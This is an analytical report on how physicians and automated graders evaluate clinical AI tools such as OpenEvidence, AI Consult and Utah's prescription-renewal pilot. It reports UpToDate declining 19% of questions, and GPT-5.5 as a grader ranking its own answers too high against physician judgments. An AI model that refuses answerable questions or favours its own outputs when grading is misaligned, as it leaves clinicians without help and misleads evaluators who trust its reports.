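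UpToDate may have scored low because it refused to answer 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the three general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.68, close to Gemini's score. A doctor might reasonably prefer a tool that sometimes declines to answer, but an average score doesn't distinguish refusals from bad answers.

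### The review of OpenEvidence users' questions

The NYU paper came out on June 12, 2026. Palmer reports that three days later OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers if they would run a new comparison, and that they published a preprint less than two weeks after that. The preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), introduces a benchmark called Real-POCQi.

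OpenEvidence supplied 3,600 questions that US physicians had asked it between June 7 and 14, 100 from each of 36 specialties. An LLM lightly reworded them to remove anything that could identify a person. Physicians received questions in their own specialty, each with answers from two of four systems, and judged which answer was better on five dimensions. They could rate one answer "somewhat better" or "much better", or rate the two "about equal". The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons covering 620 of the questions.

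Feng and colleagues report the results as win differences:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 80 of 200 comparisons, loses 50 and ties 70 has a win difference of (80 − 50) / 200, or 15%. A win difference of zero means the system had as many wins as losses. A system with 30 wins, no losses and 170 ties would also have a win difference of 15%, so the figure doesn't show how often raters saw no difference.

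In the main analysis, physicians saw only the text of the answers, without the lists of references:

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

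OpenEvidence had a clear lead on accuracy (confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), but it won fewer than half of its comparisons. Physicians judged it more accurate in 45% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, 41% with Gemini and 38% with Claude. Against GPT-5.5, it lost 15% and tied the other 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, its lead fell to 9.6 points.

OpenEvidence's largest lead, on source quality, is also the hardest to interpret. Physicians judged which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing the references. They could only go by what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline, so an answer that named its sources had an advantage whether or not those sources were better. Among a separate group of 49 physicians who saw the references, OpenEvidence's lead on source quality was larger, at 59.3 points. But references can also reveal which system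 wrote an answer, so the blinding was weaker in this group.

### Who answered the survey, and how carefully

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. With so few taking part, the raters may differ from other physicians in ways that matter, such as their interest in AI. About half had an OpenEvidence account. Account holders gave OpenEvidence a 33.8-point lead on accuracy, while the others gave it a 22.6-point lead. Familiarity with the product may therefore have enlarged its lead, but can't be the only explanation.

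Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, during which they had to read a question and two answers and make five judgments. The two example answers that Feng and colleagues print, about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, total almost 600 words, which take about two minutes just to read. Specialists can skim familiar material, but few could have had time to look anything up.

Agreement between the physicians was also low. Two physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but this counts any two verdicts within one point of each other on the five-point scale, such as "about equal" and "A is somewhat better". Two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time by this standard. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues' description of the higher figures as moderate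 to high is generous.

Careless or inconsistent ratings would normally make two systems look more alike, so they can't by themselves produce a 25-point lead. The short times are a bigger concern if hurried physicians relied on the same shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer or the one that mentions a guideline.

### Why the results differ

| | NYU review | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Users of NYU's internal GPT | Users of OpenEvidence |
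| Raters | 12 physicians, no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared |
| Qualities found only in this review | Clarity, safety | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both reviews, scoring well above OpenEvidence in one and doing worse than it in the other, so newer general-purpose models don't explain the opposite results. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it has no public version numbers, so outsiders can't tell what changed. The NYU team's MedQA and HealthBench results are less fair to OpenEvidence, because its answers to those questions dated from September 2025, while the general-purpose models' answers dated from February 2026.

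Each review used questions that had originally been put to one kind of system, and that kind of system won. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and bring it those questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, questions from OpenEvidence's users will favor OpenEvidence, and questions put to a hospital's GPT will favor GPT and similar models.

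Question length may matter too. Eric Oermann, the NYU paper's senior author, told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to ask short questions, and Palmer describes the Real-POCQi questions as far longer. But the 20 randomly chosen questions that Feng and colleagues print are each one sentence or less. One asks what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which didn't come from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points, with a wide confidence interval (3.3 to 25.3). The source of the questions could therefore explain part of its lead on Real-POCQi, but probably not all of it. The NYU team's automated graders had scored OpenEvidence below the general-purpose models on HealthBench questions. The two teams used different samples of the benchmark and different versions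 of the systems, but the contrast suggests that the grading method also mattered.

A ranking can depend heavily on the task even when the grader stays the same. In a third study, the Chinese benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, OpenEvidence came first of ten systems on the real laboratory reports but seventh on the short written cases.

The two reviews judged different qualities. Only the NYU physicians rated clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst, and only Feng and colleagues asked about the quality of sources, where it did best. This difference alone could have made the same set of answers lose in one review and win in the other. It doesn't explain why the reviews disagree on accuracy, which both teams measured. The NYU researchers' replies to peer reviewers are inconsistent about accuracy: they describe OpenEvidence's correctness as "comparable" in one place, but elsewhere report the same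 two tiers of systems on every dimension, including correctness.

The NYU team used its own software to query the general-purpose models, but OpenEvidence didn't offer the team an API (a connection through which software can send questions to a system directly). The researchers instead typed every question into the browser version by hand and copied the answers. One peer reviewer objected that a browser version can have hidden instructions and length limits. The researchers replied that clinicians use the product in this form, which is a fair reason to test it that way.

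Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API because copying from a web page can damage an answer's layout or cut it short. They also displayed all answers in the same format. If copying removed headings or ran lists together in the NYU review, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's clarity score in particular. This could partly explain the complaints about disorganized answers, but nobody has tested it.

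**Length.** Physicians in Real-POCQi tended to judge the longer of two answers to be more accurate:

| System | Win difference on accuracy when its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, so brevity may explain much of its last-place finish. On completeness, it scored −41.4 when its answer was shorter and +29.2 when its answer was longer. A longer answer can include more of what a doctor needs, so this effect isn't necessarily a bias. OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter, and overall its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's. Length therefore can't explain its win, but it strongly affects the order of the other three.

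A peer reviewer suggested that the NYU team match the length or format of the answers. The team declined, arguing that a wordy answer is a drawback for a clinician and should count against a system. That makes sense for a hospital choosing between finished products, but it is less useful for learning whether the clinical tools have weaker medical knowledge or only present it badly.

Real-POCQi matches raters by specialty, which is an advantage, especially for judging accuracy. Comparing two answers side by side also makes small differences visible. A physician might give two good answers a 4 when scoring them separately, but prefer one when seeing them together. Side-by-side comparison could therefore make a small advantage look large, but it wouldn't make the worse answer look like the better one.

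Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that the study's overall ratings would favor general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. Fluency could also have swayed the Real-POCQi physicians, but they preferred OpenEvidence.

To find out which differences matter most, researchers could collect new answers to both sets of questions from every system in the same way, then have one group of specialists judge them by both methods. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings. The NYU team has released its rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so other researchers can carry out only half of this test.

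### Automated graders on the same pairs

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the pairs of answers that the physicians had seen. The models received the same five questions and didn't know which system had written which answer. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the physicians' using Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and tau depends on how many of those pairs two rankings put in the same order:

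tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and a random ranking averages 0. These are the averages for the five dimensions, with the number of matching pairs they imply:

| Grader | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 3.8 |
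| All three models combined | −0.07 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 2.4 |

As a grader, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than a random ranking would, mainly because it ranked its own answers too high, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The physicians had ranked those answers last on all five dimensions. Combining the three graders gave worse results than using Gemini or Claude alone.

The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on every dimension, and the graders generally did too. Ranking it first guarantees a match with the physicians on at least three of the six pairs, and so a tau of at least 0. GPT-5.5's average tau was negative, so it must have ranked another system first on at least one dimension.

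Tau also slightly understates how well the graders did. The physicians' win differences for Claude and Gemini on accuracy were only 0.6 points apart, so a grader that reversed those two got a lower tau without making a clear mistake. The researchers also had the graders use minimal reasoning, and the graders might have done better with more.

Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when three leading models scored answers using physicians' rubrics. The graders in Real-POCQi had only a one-line question for each dimension, such as which response is more factually accurate. A detailed rubric probably leaves less room for self-preference, so the two findings are compatible.

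Self-preference may have skewed the NYU study's HealthBench results, because the three general-purpose models tested also made up the grading panel. A majority vote can overrule one model that favors itself, but not a preference that all three share. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that LLM graders "tend to reward family resemblance". The Real-POCQi results only partly support this, since the graders usually preferred OpenEvidence to models from their own family. One of the NYU paper's peer reviewers asked the team to treat the physician ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary, and the team agreed.

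### The dispute over interests

OpenEvidence attacked the NYU paper soon after it appeared. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes three of its objections. The company argued that other LLMs had seen the benchmark questions and answers. It also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, citing an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20% lower for not using a particular email header. Finally, it objected that the NYU team had added the physician review only after peer reviewers criticized the benchmarks.

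The peer-review record confirms the third point, but adding missing evidence is a normal result of peer review. Contamination and HealthBench's style rules are fair objections to the benchmark scores, but they don't apply to the physicians' ratings of 100 private questions. OpenEvidence separately criticized those ratings, saying the team didn't clearly explain how it selected the questions. Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate also criticized the sample as limited and impossible to reproduce.

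The company's most serious allegation is an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the NYU researchers asked for access to its API to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Spichak reports that the company sent Nature Medicine a letter calling for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the researchers stand by their results and disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution require. The paper was submitted on December 1, 2025, but without a date for the alleged request, it is unclear which came first.

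Real-POCQi discloses that OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions make the analysis hard to bias, but OpenEvidence still has the advantage of being tested on questions from its own users.

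Nature Medicine's publisher, Springer Nature, has since agreed to let OpenEvidence retrieve and cite its content, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026). The August 2026 agreement gives the publisher a commercial link to one side of the dispute. OpenEvidence has similar agreements with the publishers of other leading medical journals, and there is no sign that this agreement has affected the journal's handling of the complaint.

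The disagreement was still unresolved in November, when Zhao and colleagues cited the two reviews as reaching opposite conclusions. According to a critique they also cited, the NYU paper's conclusion is open to question because its benchmarks were limited in scope.

More independent tests would help, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer in July that the company would grant researchers API access case by case, but not for multiple-choice benchmarks or tests that some models have clearly memorized. Six weeks later, Bruce reported, the company announced its perfect score on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark.

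## Physician review before release and in working clinics

The disputed comparisons of OpenEvidence with general-purpose models involved products that doctors could already use. Physicians also review systems earlier, when a company or government is deciding whether to let people use them, and later, once clinics are using them.

### OpenAI's review of ChatGPT for Clinicians

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, physicians who advise the company tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work in clinical care, documentation and research. They rated 99.6% of the responses "safe and accurate", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TechTarget. For 355 examples, three independent physicians specified which sources an answer should cite, and OpenAI compared the product's citations with theirs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

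The questions came from real work, which is an advantage over invented cases. But the raters advised the company and presumably knew which product they were testing. They could also easily have overlooked what the answers left out.

The 99.6% figure depends on how strictly the physicians defined "safe and accurate". In the HealthBench data, clinicians judged answers free of factual errors 78.8% of the time. Those answers came from older models, and the questions may have been harder, but a more lenient standard among the physicians behind the 99.6% figure could also explain part of the gap. ChatGPT for Clinicians earned 59% of the points on HealthBench Professional, so a response can be judged safe and still miss many of the points in a rubric.

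OpenAI also uses physicians' judgments while developing its models. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, noting where one misses context or sounds too confident, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics. The total is far larger than 6,924, but it presumably covers many models, so we can infer little from it about how often any one product fails.

If each of the 6,924 conversations contributed one response, the 0.4% that the physicians did not consider safe and accurate would be about 28 responses. At a million questions a day, the same rate would produce 4,000 such responses. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27% to 0.58%, or 2,700 to 5,800 responses a day.

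Like other counts of unsafe answers, the percentage doesn't show how serious the 28 failures were, but the decision to release the product should depend mainly on the severe ones.

### Rare errors and the size of a review

Suppose that none of the 28 failures was severe. The true rate of severe errors could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. If severe errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

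(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 6,924 cases, 3 / *n* is about 0.043%, or 430 severe errors per million questions. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, physicians would have to review 300,000 cases without finding a severe error.

A review can also miss a rarer problem. If a severe error occurs once in 10,000 questions, a review of 6,924 has about a 50% chance of containing none. At a million questions a day, that error would occur about 100 times daily.

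The rule assumes that the physicians recognize every severe error they see and that future questions resemble those in the review. If the physicians recognize only half of the severe errors, the limit doubles. The rate in a small group can also be much higher than the overall limit. If 1% of the conversations concerned pregnant patients, the review included only about 69 such conversations. Even if none of those 69 contained a severe error, the true rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 4%.

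On November 16, 2026, OpenAI published a smaller review of a more demanding use, in which GPT-6 Astra worked through simulated inboxes in electronic health records, clicking and typing as a person would. In one task, it read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver and left them unsent for a clinician to approve. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers gave it a 99% clinical safety rating across 325 tasks and that physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

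If the 99% refers to whole tasks, about three were unsafe, and the true unsafe rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.7%. OpenAI ran the model at its maximum reasoning effort, so a clinic that chooses a faster or cheaper setting may get worse results.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

A review of an AI tool's answers can't show whether clinicians treat patients better with it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested this by giving a tool called AI Consult to only half of its clinicians. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from almost 40,000 visits.

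AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When a clinician finishes a field, such as diagnosis or medications, and moves to the next, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a color, an explanation and an action to consider. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision. Missing vital signs, for example, trigger a red warning. In one visit, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

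Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The main analysis starts on March 1 to allow clinicians a month to get used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

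The table gives the relative reduction in errors. The error rates are approximate, calculated from these reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI Consult | Error rate without it | Error rate with it | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 28% | 19% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 35% | 31% | 0.29 |
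| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% | 29% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% | 50% | 0.22 |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. This rate is high partly because they counted missing patient advice and missing follow-up plans as errors, as well as wrong drugs.

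The low kappas make the absolute error rates unreliable, but as in Real-POCQi, inconsistent ratings are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The larger concern is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters versus 490 by the end), and a physician may accept a diagnosis more readily when the notes explain it. Some of the improvement could therefore be in record-keeping. But the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medications, which longer notes can't easily explain.

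OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The blinding limits how much this could have affected the ratings.

The tool had less effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to act on it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda made the tool faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of such visits then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

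### What happened to the patients

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Patients' reports were also a questionable measure of good care. Patients who received medication that physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it.

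Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have access to AI Consult, although it was issuing red warnings in the background. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level. That clinician had AI Consult, which recommended oxygen, but may never have seen the warning because the display was still unreliable.

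A randomized trial then tested the tool's effect on patients. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

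The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool telephoned the patients, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. If clinics like this had more treatment failures for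 other reasons, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

The trial therefore leaves open whether AI Consult helps patients. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that the tool would halve failures from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect when most patients recover anyway. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

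Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case is weak evidence that the tool works, but a child with a missed heart defect might well seem fine two weeks later.

The safety results are similarly limited. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the AI group had only 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the tool could still seriously harm as many as 1 in 1,600 patients. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

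The physicians' ratings show where the process works and where it fails, which the outcome data can't show. The panel judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan more appropriate when clinicians had the tool. It also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians followed 195 of the warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 warnings were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice. Physicians in NOHARM's randomized study also left good AI recommendations out of their plans. A better model would help little in such cases, so Penda has at least as much to gain from finding out why clinicians disregard the warnings as from improving the model.

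### Utah's prescription renewals

AI Consult leaves every decision to a clinician, but Utah is testing whether an AI system can perform well enough to act before a doctor has checked its decision. The state waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

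The pilot has three phases, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes:

| Phase | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Renewals soon after the system has issued them |
| 3 | A random sample |

Phase 1 originally covered the first 250 patients and phase 2 the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system could renew 192 drugs, so 250 renewals would have averaged little more than one per drug. Utah has since changed the terms so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

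This is a clear improvement, because good results with cholesterol drugs are weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. But 250 renewals per group is still a small sample. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 1 in 83.

Utah measures performance mainly by how often the AI and the physician agree. A similar pilot by another company, Legion Health, must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second, but any of them could involve a dangerous drug.

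If most requests are routine, a system can also reach high raw agreement with physicians while approving every unsafe request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires separate agreement rates for the requests the AI accepts and those it denies. That helps, but the share of physicians' refusals that the AI also refused would be more useful.

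In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

That answer is less reassuring if the physicians and the AI are missing the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) compares the pharmacy dispensing record with a full medical record. The dispensing record may not show that a patient's kidneys have deteriorated or that a hospital recently stopped a drug. If the AI and the physician both work from it, they can agree and both be wrong.

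The office concedes that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. It argues that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that running out of medicine also harms patients.

Clinicians' objections changed the pilot. Utah removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. The memorandum also proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before renewing blood thinners and refer any patient who reported them to a physician. The office wanted Doctronic to delete a clause saying the company could not be liable for malpractice.

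About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had classed the system's disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The pilot had not yet produced robust evidence of benefit, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The system was still in phase 1 in May 2026. Its first term ran to October 2026, and it can continue beyond that only if the state grants an extension, up to a maximum of two 12-month extensions.

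### What the law requires as evidence

Utah could waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

US law sets no single standard of clinical evidence for medical question-answering AI. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions, such as not analyzing medical images and letting them independently review the basis for its advice. Makers of exempt software don't have to give the FDA clinical evidence. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

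For software that does count as a device, the evidence required depends on the risk and on what is already on the market. A maker can often get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, sometimes without a clinical trial. High-risk devices normally need clinical data.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no matching exemption for advice that a doctor can check. The maker of software intended to guide diagnosis or treatment must produce a clinical evaluation, and an outside body normally assesses the product before it goes on sale. The evaluation can use published studies or data on an equivalent product, so a new trial isn't always necessary. The maker must also keep collecting clinical data once the product is on sale. The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties such as risk management and human oversight, which take effect in stages, but it doesn't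 require a clinical trial.

Both systems depend heavily on the maker's stated purpose. A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside them if its maker doesn't offer it for medical use, even though many people ask it medical questions. Unlike Utah, neither system sets a minimum number of answers for physicians to review. The maker of an exempt tool can therefore decide how many answers doctors check and what counts as safe.
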